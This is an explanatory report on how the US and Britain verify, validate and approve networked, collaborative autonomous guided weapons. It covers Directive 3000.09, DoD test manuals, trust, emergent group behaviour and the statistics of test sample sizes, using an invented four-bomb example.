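# Verification and Validation of Networked, Collaborative Autonomous Weapons Before Fielding

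## What these weapons do and what trusting them means

Networked, collaborative and autonomous (NCA) weapons are guided weapons that exchange data in flight and divide an attack among themselves, within limits that people load before launch. Before an armed force fields such weapons, meaning it hands them to a unit for use, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for a commander to release them. Engineers call producing that evidence verification and validation. For an ordinary guided bomb, this is routine. The builder states what the bomb must do, testers drop a number of them under chosen conditions, and an authority reviews the results. But much of what a group of NCA weapons does depends on events after release, and a test programme can stage only a small part of those events.

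In 2010 the US Air Force study *Technology Horizons* concluded that engineers could build highly autonomous systems, but that only fairly low levels of autonomy could be approved for use because suitable methods of verification and validation were lacking. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) repeated that finding and called the testing of all possible states and inputs "an unachievable goal". It also cited an observation by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that the autonomous technology then in service had bypassed the formal test process because wartime demand for it was urgent.

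### What each of the three words adds

A conventional guided bomb steers to coordinates or a laser spot. It has no information about the bomb beside it, so it continues to its target even if another bomb has already destroyed that target.

A networked weapon has a radio, so it can use a position measured by another weapon when its own view is poor. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fitted a radio to a modified Small Diameter Bomb in a programme called Golden Horde. AFRL lists three enabling parts: a seeker that homes on transmitters jamming GPS, a software-defined radio, and a processor that holds the collaborative algorithms. The weapons in a group can differ. In AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate*, Colonel Garry Haase, who commanded the laboratory's munitions directorate, described a group in which one or two members carry the advanced sensor while others serve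 as decoys.

Collaboration adds a rule for dividing the work. AFRL calls its rule "play calling", a term from American football. In AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2021), a play is a coordinated behaviour that the group switches on or off when predefined conditions hold, and the weapons carry a playbook of plays acceptable for the mission. In Haase's example, the group detects a threat that now matters more than its original target, so two weapons divert to attack it while the rest continue.

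Autonomy means that the weapons act on the result without human approval. The Department of Defense strategy distinguishes autonomous systems, which can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated, from automated ones, which can perform only the specific actions their designers gave them. A playbook falls between the two, because people wrote every play but nobody chose the particular combination of moment, weapon and target. AFRL calls its weapons semi-autonomous because they engage only targets or target groups that an operator selected during planning. Under the American directive on the subject, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. The label affects which official reviews apply but matters less to a tester, because software makes the final match between weapon and target in both cases.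 Neither label implies machine learning, since an autonomous system may run entirely on hand-written rules.

Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters share much of this vocabulary but pose a different problem. The US Air Force calls its versions Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (2026), a fighter pilot gave one of them broad tactical instructions in flight and its software worked out the manoeuvres. Armed tests have divided the work similarly. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article on an investors' site, describes a July firing in which the software received the target data and a person then authorised the shot. The article also says that the Air Force always reserves weapon release for a human operator. Stassis (2026),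 in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that a second type had fired a missile at a digital target by December.

A person stays in contact with the aircraft, at least while the radio works, and the aircraft returns, so engineers can inspect it and fly it again. A group of glide bombs allows neither contact nor recovery. Both kinds of system rely on mission autonomy software, which chooses tactical actions and is separate from the software that keeps the vehicle flying. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force awarded separate contracts for the aircraft and for this software. The mission autonomy software therefore needs its own approval, separate from the airframe's.

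### Four weapons, one list

Suppose a fighter releases four glide weapons, A, B, C and D, toward a stretch of coast. The example is invented but modeled on AFRL's bombs. AFCEA's *Networked Munitions Take Flight* describes a trial in which four of them linked up.

Before take-off, a planner loads the same instructions into each weapon. These define a permitted area of 30 by 20 kilometres, outside which no weapon may strike. The ranked target list starts with an air-defence radar, followed by a northern missile launcher, a southern missile launcher and a command post. The instructions also set a fail-safe location, a patch of empty sea inside the area, where a weapon dives if it cannot reach any permitted target. Twice a second, each weapon broadcasts its position, its condition and its seeker's detections over a shared data link.

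The weapons have no leader. Each one runs the same calculation on the data it has received, taking the targets in order of rank and assigning each to the nearest free weapon. At the start, this sends A to the radar, B to the northern launcher, C to the southern launcher and D to the command post. If the others receive nothing from a weapon for two seconds, they count it as lost. The remaining weapon with the lowest-ranked target then switches to the lost weapon's target if that target ranks higher than its own.

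### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines verification as the process of assessing how well a system meets a specification requirement. Validation assesses whether the system meets the operational need of the people who asked for it, in the most realistic environment testers can achieve. Test and evaluation supplies evidence for both by running the system under chosen conditions, comparing what happens with the requirements, and judging the result. Builders use the results of developmental testing, while the people who must decide on fielding rely on operational testing.

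The two-second rule shows how a system can pass verification and fail validation. Testers shut B down a hundred times in a laboratory, and each time D takes over the northern launcher, as the specification requires. The group then flies a realistic mission along the coast, where a ridge blocks B's radio for three seconds. D counts B as lost and turns for the northern launcher. B, which has also received nothing, counts the other three as lost and turns for the radar, the highest target on the list. When contact returns, both weapons are too low to turn back. Two weapons strike the radar, one strikes each launcher, and the command post survives. Nothing broke, and the software met its specification. But the specification treated silence as loss, and the laboratory tests didn't expose that mistake because B really had been shut down in each one.

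More laboratory trials of the same kind would not have exposed the error. *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, a Department of Defense web page on uncrewed aircraft, warns that hidden assumptions in the general approach may cause more problems than anything the tests explicitly cover.

The builders could change the rule, or keep it and narrow the operating envelope, meaning the stated conditions (area, targets, weather, communications, opposition) for which someone has assured the group's behaviour. An envelope that excluded high ground between the weapons would be accurate, but on many coasts it would make the weapons useless. The same Pentagon page calls for proof of competence at the mission as well as of safety, since four weapons that always dived into the empty sea would satisfy almost any safety requirement and still fail the mission.

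Certification is formal acknowledgement, by an authority with the power to approve, that a system meets specific requirements. People make this decision based on the evidence. Under the Department of Defense strategy, test results alone do not constitute acceptance of a risk or authority to operate. If the requirements are faulty, so is the certification based on them. An authority that had only the laboratory results could properly have certified the two-second rule.

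### Trust, and trust that the evidence justifies

*How much trust is enough?*, a page on military ethics, gives a common definition of trust as a state of mind in which a person accepts being vulnerable because of positive expectations about how another will behave. These expectations need not be correct, so the Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes trust, which belongs to people and varies with their training and personality, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system and which testers can measure more objectively.

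*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's research review, argues that trust guides people's reliance on automation when complexity and unanticipated situations make complete understanding impractical, and that people often fail to rely on it appropriately. Justified trust is reliance that matches what the evidence shows a system can do, and in which conditions. A commander with justified trust in the four weapons would release them over open water and hold them back near the ridge. Refusing to use them over open water, despite good results there, would also be a mismatch, and crews sent in their place could be killed.

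Confidence differs from trust. It is a feeling, and people can feel completely sure without any evidence. (Statisticians use the word differently, for a calculated property of a sample.) Habit is also different from trust. A unit that has released the weapons fifty times over the sea without trouble may stop questioning them, but those releases give no information about how the weapons behave over ridges.

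Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, identify a kind of trust that depends only on judging whether something is predictable or reliable, so it suits any artefact, including weapons. Tests can support this kind of trust directly, but they support it less well as a system gains freedom to respond to its surroundings, because that freedom makes its behaviour harder to predict.

The operator who loads the list and the area has to trust that D will take over if B fails, and that no weapon will leave the area. Repeated runs in a simulator can build or correct that trust. A commander will seldom see such runs, and has to trust the process that approved the behaviour instead. That means trusting that testers tried the right conditions, reported the failures, and tested the same version that is in the weapons. A paper from the British defence institute RUSI argues that performance and reliability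 alone cannot produce trust in military AI, and that organisation, command structures, culture and leadership also have to change.

The 2015 strategy explains why this difference used to matter less. It says certification removed the need for trust by exercising every operational situation in simulation and test. Once testers can no longer do that, the certificate depends on which situations they choose to test, and the commander relies on that choice. The two sorts of trust can then diverge. An operator may rightly trust the behaviour of last year's software when the weapons now run this year's, or may distrust a group of weapons whose approval is sound.

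In plain words, a commander would need the following to be true before releasing the four weapons:

- The conditions of the day lie inside the operating envelope, including the terrain and the jamming that the enemy is likely to attempt.
- The list and the area describe what the commander means to attack, and the seekers can tell those targets from civilian objects that resemble them.
- No weapon will strike outside the area, even with a dead radio or a damaged wing.
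- The group will destroy the high-ranked targets often enough to be worth sending.
- A weapon without a target will go to the fail-safe location, and that location is empty.
- The software on board is the software that the authority approved.
- Someone has estimated the remaining chance of failure, and the commander has the authority to accept it.

The list requires testers to know the limits of their evidence. Accordingly, the Department of Defense guidebook asks them to report the conditions in which performance is uncertain, as well as those in which the system works or fails. The list does not require perfection, and the Department of Defense strategy points out that unease about fielding a system without exhaustive testing rests on a mistaken belief that existing military software has been tested that thoroughly.

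### Why a group is harder to assure than one vehicle

Most items on that list would also apply to a single weapon. Each is harder to show for a group, partly because a group can be in many more situations. Four weapons have twelve one-way radio paths between them. If each path is either working or not, there are 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, possible patterns at any moment. Ten weapons have ninety paths and about 10<sup>27</sup> patterns. Positions, weather and targets multiply these figures, and so does time, since what the group does now depends on what it did a few seconds ago. The 2015 strategy calls this state-space explosion. Testers can group many of the patterns together because they are equivalent, but someone first has to show which ones are.

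Interaction also creates faults that no single weapon contains. Suppose that B and C are almost equally far from the northern launcher and closing on it. Each uses its own current position and a position for the other that is up to half a second old, so the other appears farther away than it is. Each therefore calculates that it is the closer one, and both go to the same launcher. Engineers call such results emergent behaviour, meaning patterns in the group that are difficult or impossible to predict from knowledge of its members. Designers can add a tie-break, such as serial number, but then they have to test it together with every other rule. According to the guidebook, testing assembled systems is necessary but not sufficient to detect all emergent behaviour, and delay on data links is among the things that make integration harder.

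Messages can also be lost altogether, which is worse than delay. If B reports that it has lost height and can no longer reach the northern launcher, the calculation has B and C exchange targets. If C does not receive the report, it keeps the southern launcher as its target, B heads there too, and no weapon attacks the northern one unless a later message corrects the error in time. Asking C to confirm receipt helps only partly, because the confirmation can also be lost, and B then cannot tell whether the report or the reply went missing.

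Shared software undermines the usual argument for sending several weapons, which is that they are unlikely to all fail together. If each of four weapons has a one in a hundred chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in a hundred million missions. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a mechanical fault such as a jammed fin. But a programming error is in all four weapons, and if one mission in a hundred meets the condition that triggers it, all four can fail on that mission.

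Finally, the group faces an opponent who can adapt. The 2015 strategy says an environment can be unpredictable partly because it contains actors who make their own decisions, so that each side's moves alter the other's. An enemy who worked out the two-second rule could jam the data link for three seconds. Each weapon would then count itself the only survivor and turn for the radar, and the enemy would lose one radar or decoy but keep both launchers and the command post. The strategy notes that certification of earlier systems often assumed a human operator would make up for such brittleness. These weapons have no operator after release, and a success rate that testers measured before the enemy had seen them may not hold by the tenth raid.

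## What official rules require before fielding

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which binds every part of the Department of Defense. The first version, dated 21 November 2012, set guidelines to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years, and Michael Horowitz, then its director of emerging capabilities policy, described the changes to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found clarification and no substantial change. The main practical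 difference was that the new version set out the steps for seeking approval for a weapon. Under the 2012 version, an analyst told Breaking Defense, people seeking approval did not necessarily know whom to ask or how to start.

### The standard the evidence has to meet

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed platforms. The directive therefore applies to weapons that use a scouting drone's reports, but not to the drone on its own.

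The design of any weapon within its scope must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when people use force. The glossary does not define that phrase, and nothing in the directive requires a person to approve each strike. Verification, validation and testing must then provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

- function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures;
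- complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and the consequences of failure.

The four glide weapons with the two-second rule would have trouble meeting the requirements on this list. The laboratory trials in which testers shut B down included no adversary, so they provide little evidence on the first item. Testers would need someone to play the enemy, with enough time to study the weapons and think of jamming the data link for three seconds. The weapons cannot get further input from an operator after release, so meeting the second item depends entirely on their breaking off correctly and diving into the empty patch of sea.

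The department's broad definition of failure covers coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The builders of the four weapons could not excuse the mission along the coast by saying that the specification never mentioned a ridge. When two weapons hit the radar and none hit the command post, the group failed. It did not commit an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive is chiefly concerned with preventing unintended engagements, and it defines minimising failure as reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives.

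The directive requires test plans to establish reliability to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". It gives no figure for "sufficient" or "acceptable", and sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements, minimum number of trials or level of statistical confidence. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the department still regarded setting those thresholds as work to be done in 2023.

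There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out, because the same directive applies to a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles and to a glide bomb that flies over fishing villages. Any single figure would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But without a number, two panels could read identical results, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the directive. Suppose that in 200 simulated missions one of the four weapons strikes a fishing boat once. One panel might accept this because the unit expects to fight in waters off an empty coast, while another might reject it. A builder therefore cannot determine from the directive how much testing to pay for.

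### Which weapons need senior approval

All weapons within the directive's scope need testing. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

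At the earlier review, officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check, for example, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target, and that the builders have a plan for realistic testing. Before fielding, they need results from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and operators must have training that explains the weapon's limitations. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, input data or use that could cause failures. Fielding here means any operational use, however the weapon was bought, so it includes sending a prototype to a unit for combat but not taking one on an exercise.

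Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision and against equipment only;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two restrictions;
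- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

Exempt weapons do not need the senior review, but they must still meet the testing requirements. Officials must also document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

For collaborative weapons, the semi-autonomous exemption matters most. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the department intends it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The planner of the four glide weapons chose every target on their list, so the weapons are semi-autonomous and no senior review takes place. Even with identical seekers, radios and code, the weapons would be autonomous if the planner had instead set them to strike any air-defence radar of a certain model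 inside the permitted area, because the software would then select the targets. Three officials would have to approve them.

Collaboration alone does not seem to affect how a weapon is classified. A semi-autonomous weapon may prioritize among selected targets and time its own shot, provided that the operator still chooses the targets. Dividing four chosen targets among four weapons appears to be allowed under that rule. If so, the joint decisions that make a group hard to assure do not affect whether senior officials review it. Colonel Haase's example, in which a group detects a more important threat and diverts two weapons, could be classified either way, depending on whether the planner had already listed that threat.

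Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. For a group of weapons, the difficulty is partly the word "intended". The department classifies a weapon by its planned use, so a weapon whose software can do more can still qualify as semi-autonomous. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. This rule protects against misuse by people who know it, but it does not produce test evidence about the mode left unused.

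### Waivers, and changes after approval

If there is an urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver and requires no public notice. A programme with a waiver must still test its weapon, because the waiver does not cover the section on testing, but the senior officials no longer have to check that the tests were good enough.

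A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review at both stages if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved and go beyond it. The environment and the expected countermeasures can change even when the weapon does not. If officials approved the four weapons for open water, using them along a coast with ridges would be a change of environment. If an enemy began to jam the data link in three-second bursts, the expected countermeasures would change. The directive does not specify how large a difference must be to count as substantial.

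Smaller changes require retesting but not a new senior review. After the initial operational tests, testers must confirm that a change has not degraded critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states, which the department defines as variables or vectors that reflect the system's status. Each new or revised state needs additional tests, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. If the change alters the possible transitions between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

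The builders might repair the two-second rule by adding a condition, so that a weapon counts as silent after two seconds without a message and as lost only after five. Each of the four weapons keeps a record of the other three, which makes twelve records in the group. Adding a third possible entry to each record raises the number of combinations from 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, to 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441. Nobody can fly a separate test for each, so someone has to decide which combinations to treat as the same state. The directive gives no guidance on this because it has no separate provisions for groups that decide jointly.

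These rules are in some tension with another requirement. Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service. Every correction needs retesting, but a unit under attack will want it before the retesting is finished.

### Procedures for testers

The directive specifies what tests must establish but leaves most of the method open. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.101, supplies procedures for operational testing. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled. A typical case is a seeker that has learned to recognise missile launchers from labelled pictures.

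The manual separates the pictures into four sets. Developers train the software on one set and adjust it with a second. Developers and testers share a third, so that both measure the finished software in the same way. Only testers have access to the fourth, independent set, which shares no examples with the others and represents real operating conditions. It includes kinds of examples the software has never processed and allows for erroneous inputs.

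Testers withhold a set of test pictures so that developers cannot tune the software to pass. Suppose the developers' pictures show launchers on dry ground at noon. The software may have learned to recognise the short, hard shadow, and it will then score well on any test pictures from the same collection. Pictures of launchers in sea mist, or of timber lorries of the same length, would expose the mistake. Each failure that testers report gives the developers a hint about what the withheld set contains. The manual provides for the set to grow over time, which should slow the loss of secrecy.

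A withheld set of images works better for testing a seeker than for testing a group of weapons. To test the rule that divides targets among the weapons, each example would have to be a whole mission, including the terrain, lost messages and the enemy. Testers would have to build many such missions and keep them from the developers, who may well be using the same simulator.

The Department of Defense manual permits testing the learned software on its own but requires testing it inside the complete system. One reason is that engineers may compress a model to fit the onboard processor, and the compressed version can produce different outputs. Another is that other components and people use the model's output, and they may react badly to an error that looked harmless in isolation. The manual also warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a test result applies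 only to the particular model tested.

Testers must also characterise emergent behaviour in the integrated system, and the directive calls for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The requirement is sensible but hard to meet, because testers have no list of cases to test for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department plans to extend the manual to them when test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator that scores the results. The method suits tactical decisions because a simulator can count the targets destroyed at the end of a fight, even though nobody can label the correct move at every moment. A company might well choose it to train weapons to divide targets among themselves.

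The directive would still require rigorous verification and realistic trials of such a group, as it does for any weapon that uses AI, but the manual's procedures would not cover it. Testers could not simply borrow the procedure for supervised learning, because there are no labelled pictures to withhold. The group trains in a simulator instead, and may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The four invented weapons illustrate a different gap. They run on hand-written rules, so the manual covers them as an autonomous system, but its provisions on training data do not expose the two-second rule.

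The department's September 2025 guidebook describes developmental testing methods for many kinds of autonomous systems. It recommends reporting where performance remains uncertain, which is more useful to a commander than a bare finding of sufficient confidence because it indicates where to draw the operating envelope. The guidebook is only advisory, so a programme manager can ignore it without breaking an order, but skipping the tests that the directive requires would break one.

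### The update ordered in 2026

These requirements may soon change. President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon had released no new version by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*. The 2023 version therefore remains the public standard.

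The memorandum gives only a loose idea of what the update will contain. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test rigorously and adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not mention the senior review, so the drafters could keep, shorten or drop it.

Two of the White House definitions would be hard to meet if they applied to weapons. Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which goes beyond the usual practice of assuring a weapon within its operating envelope and forbidding its use elsewhere. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A commander can do that with an uncrewed aircraft while the radio link works. If a glide bomb has no link to an operator, the commander can do it only before release, unless corrective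 action includes a limit that engineers programmed in advance.

The Secretary must also review the directive every year, so a weapon could be approved for development under one version and considered for fielding under another. The memorandum called for standardised methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, by 3 October. The methods go to two White House officials for review, and some may stay secret because the instruction allows classification.

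Congress may add requirements. A Senate panel had approved rules on the subject by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would become law only if both chambers passed the same text and the president signed it or Congress overrode his veto. They would then be harder to set aside than the directive, which the department can rewrite by itself and waive in an emergency.

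The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how forces choose targets in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that a human currently initiates actions, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

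Doctrine of this kind affects whether old evidence still applies. Trials in which an operator starts every attack reveal little about how well the same operator would notice and stop a bad attack started by software. The 2023 directive requires officials to verify before fielding that doctrine, training and interfaces together allow appropriate human judgment, so a change in doctrine should prompt new trials with operators. Such doctrine does not change what testers have to show, and the directive already permits autonomous weapons that pass review.

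### Legal review and the British rules

The directive also requires lawyers to review each weapon for consistency with domestic and international law. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. Most other countries with a comparable duty have it under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, unlike Britain, has not ratified the protocol, so its reviews are based on its own policy.

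Article 36 lets each country choose its review method, does not require anyone to publish the result, and does not specify how much test evidence a lawyer needs. The lack of an evidence standard matters little for an ordinary bomb, because the legal questions mostly concern the type of warhead and its accuracy. For the four glide weapons, a lawyer has to know how often the seekers mistake a lorry for a launcher, in which weather, and what the group does after losing contact. The lawyer's conclusion can be no more reliable than the engineers' data on these points. Reviewing a single weapon would also miss faults that arise only when four of them share targets.

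A Pentagon memorandum signed on 28 September 2026 adds time pressure by calling for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. For weapons whose behaviour depends on software, whether the services can repeat a review after an update will depend on whether the update counts as such a change.

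Britain addresses autonomous weapons through its general rules for AI. The Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, and calls for senior officers with named responsibility for its ethical use. The American directive applies according to what a weapon does once someone activates it. It therefore clearly covers a group of weapons that runs on hand-written rules, which falls less clearly under rules written for AI. A learned planning tool that is not connected to any weapon is clearly covered by the British rules but less clearly by the American directive. British weapons also go through Article 36 legal review, which the AI rules supplement but do not replace.

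International rules specific to autonomous weapons remain unsettled. At talks in Geneva in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that such weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" from a draft United Nations framework, IANS reported. References to explaining and tracing a system's decisions were also dropped. The American directive still lists reliability and traceability among its principles for AI in weapons, so the United States declined to support internationally some of what it requires of its own forces. Under the remaining text, compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The text is not binding, and governments were due to decide in November whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

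## How many tests would be enough

The American directive does not put a figure on "sufficient confidence." Once an authority sets one, such as a group failing on no more than one mission in a hundred, testers can use statistics to calculate how many test releases they need.

### Counting clean releases

We can treat the four glide weapons as one unit and count a release as a failure if the group does something the authority has ruled out, such as striking outside the permitted area. If each release fails with probability p, the probability of n releases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A group with a 1% failure rate would therefore complete 100 releases without a failure with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so such a record is weak evidence that the group's failure rate is below 1%.

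Testers commonly ask for enough releases that a group with an unacceptable p would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. The number of releases, n, must then satisfy (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The minimum is 299 releases for p = 1% and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. Dividing three by p gives nearly the same result, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many releases. Each release uses up four weapons.

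| Failure rate to rule out | Clean releases needed | Weapons used |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,196 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11,980 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 12 million |

These figures are minimums because they allow no failures. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 releases to support the same claim about 1%. A group that meets the requirement may also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200 releases, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 releases without a failure.

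### What the count takes for granted

The calculation multiplies the same 1 − p by itself n times, which is correct only if the trials are independent, testers draw the conditions from real use, and the software stays the same throughout.

Repeated software tests are often not independent, because software does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs. Running one mission 299 times in a simulator therefore amounts to one trial. Thirty live releases on one calm day, over one range and with one planner, provide little more evidence. The four weapons in a release are not independent trials either, because they share their weather, target list, messages and code, and so tend to fail together. Seventy-five clean releases, containing 300 weapons, therefore rule out a group failure rate above about 4%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

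The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose that on one real mission in ten a ridge blocks a weapon's radio long enough to trigger the two-second rule, and the group then misses a target. Testers who fly 299 releases over open water will record no failures, although the true rate is 10%. To do better, they would need to know how often each condition occurs in use. A 2018 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, argues that nobody is likely to know this for autonomous systems, even without an adversary (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*). An adversary who jams the link for three seconds can cause the same failure on every mission. Realistic conditions are also hard to stage. According to Inside Defense, a trade publication, the Pentagon's testing office found no test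 range ready to test fully autonomous systems realistically.

Software usually changes during a test programme, because one purpose of testing is to find faults so they can be fixed. If a failure occurs on the 150th weapon release and the builders repair the code, the 149 clean releases before it tested an earlier version of the software. Strictly, the count restarts at zero, although an authority may decide to credit part of the earlier record.

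Builders would prefer to extrapolate from the trend in test results. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense suggests plotting major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, then fitting a curve to predict when the system will be good enough. It also warns that most such models do not account for changes in the environment. A curve fitted to open-water trials would therefore be a poor predictor of how the system performs near the coast.

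### Patterns of broken links

A group of n weapons has n(n − 1)/2 radio links, one for each pair. For simplicity, this count assumes that each link either works in both directions or is broken. Four weapons have 6 links and therefore 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, patterns of working and broken links. Eight weapons have 28 links and 2<sup>28</sup> patterns, about 268 million. A simulator that ran one pattern per second would take eight and a half years to run them all once, with everything else held fixed. The Department of Defense puts the possible combinations for an autonomous system at "billions to trillions" after adding weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates.

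If the weapons were interchangeable, the 64 patterns would reduce to 11 distinct shapes, and the 268 million to 12,346. But once each weapon has its own target and position, losing the link between A and B differs from losing the link between C and D.

The number of trials needed, 299, does not grow with the number of patterns, because random sampling gives an upper bound on the overall share of missions that fail. It is much worse at finding one rare bad pattern. Suppose that all patterns are equally likely and exactly one makes the group fail. With four weapons, 299 random trials have a better than 99% chance of including it. With eight, the chance is about one in 900,000. A pattern that rare could be ignored if links broke only by accident, but an enemy with a jammer may be able to produce it on purpose.

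### One fault in every weapon

A programming error that every weapon shares makes it far more likely that they all fail together. If each of four weapons fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, all four fail with probability 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 in a million releases. If there is also a 1% chance per release that some condition triggers the same software error in all four, the probability that all fail is at least 1 in 100, about 1,600 times higher. Doubling the group to eight reduces the chance that all fail independently to about 4 in 100 billion, but does not reduce the 1% chance of a shared failure.

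Engineers call this common-cause failure. It can result from a programming error or from people loading the software wrongly, as they did for an early Golden Horde flight. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways across an entire force, possibly at the same moment. A commander could not then make up for the loss by sending a second group.

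Having separate teams write the software for A, B, C and D may reduce shared errors, but testers still could not simply multiply the failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes the best-known test of this approach. Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 0.07% of the time, but they failed together much more often than independent programs would have, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other experimenters confirmed the result. Separate teams would not help with the two-second rule, because the mistake is in the specification and every team would reproduce it.

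### Choosing tests on purpose

Testers can learn more from a few trials by choosing them instead of drawing them at random. The oldest method is the designed experiment, in which testers vary several factors together according to a plan. For example, testing every combination of long range, sea mist and jamming, with each either present or absent, takes eight runs. Four runs are enough to estimate the effect of each difficulty if one run has all three and each of the others has just one. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, still backs designed experiments in its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) as a way to get the most information from limited resources.

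The four-run plan works if each difficulty has the same effect regardless of the others. If the weapons fail only when mist and jamming coincide, the only failure comes in the run with all three difficulties, and testers cannot tell which pair caused it. Larger plans can separate the effects of different pairs, but Sparrow and colleagues conclude that for advanced autonomous systems the range of situations is too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage.

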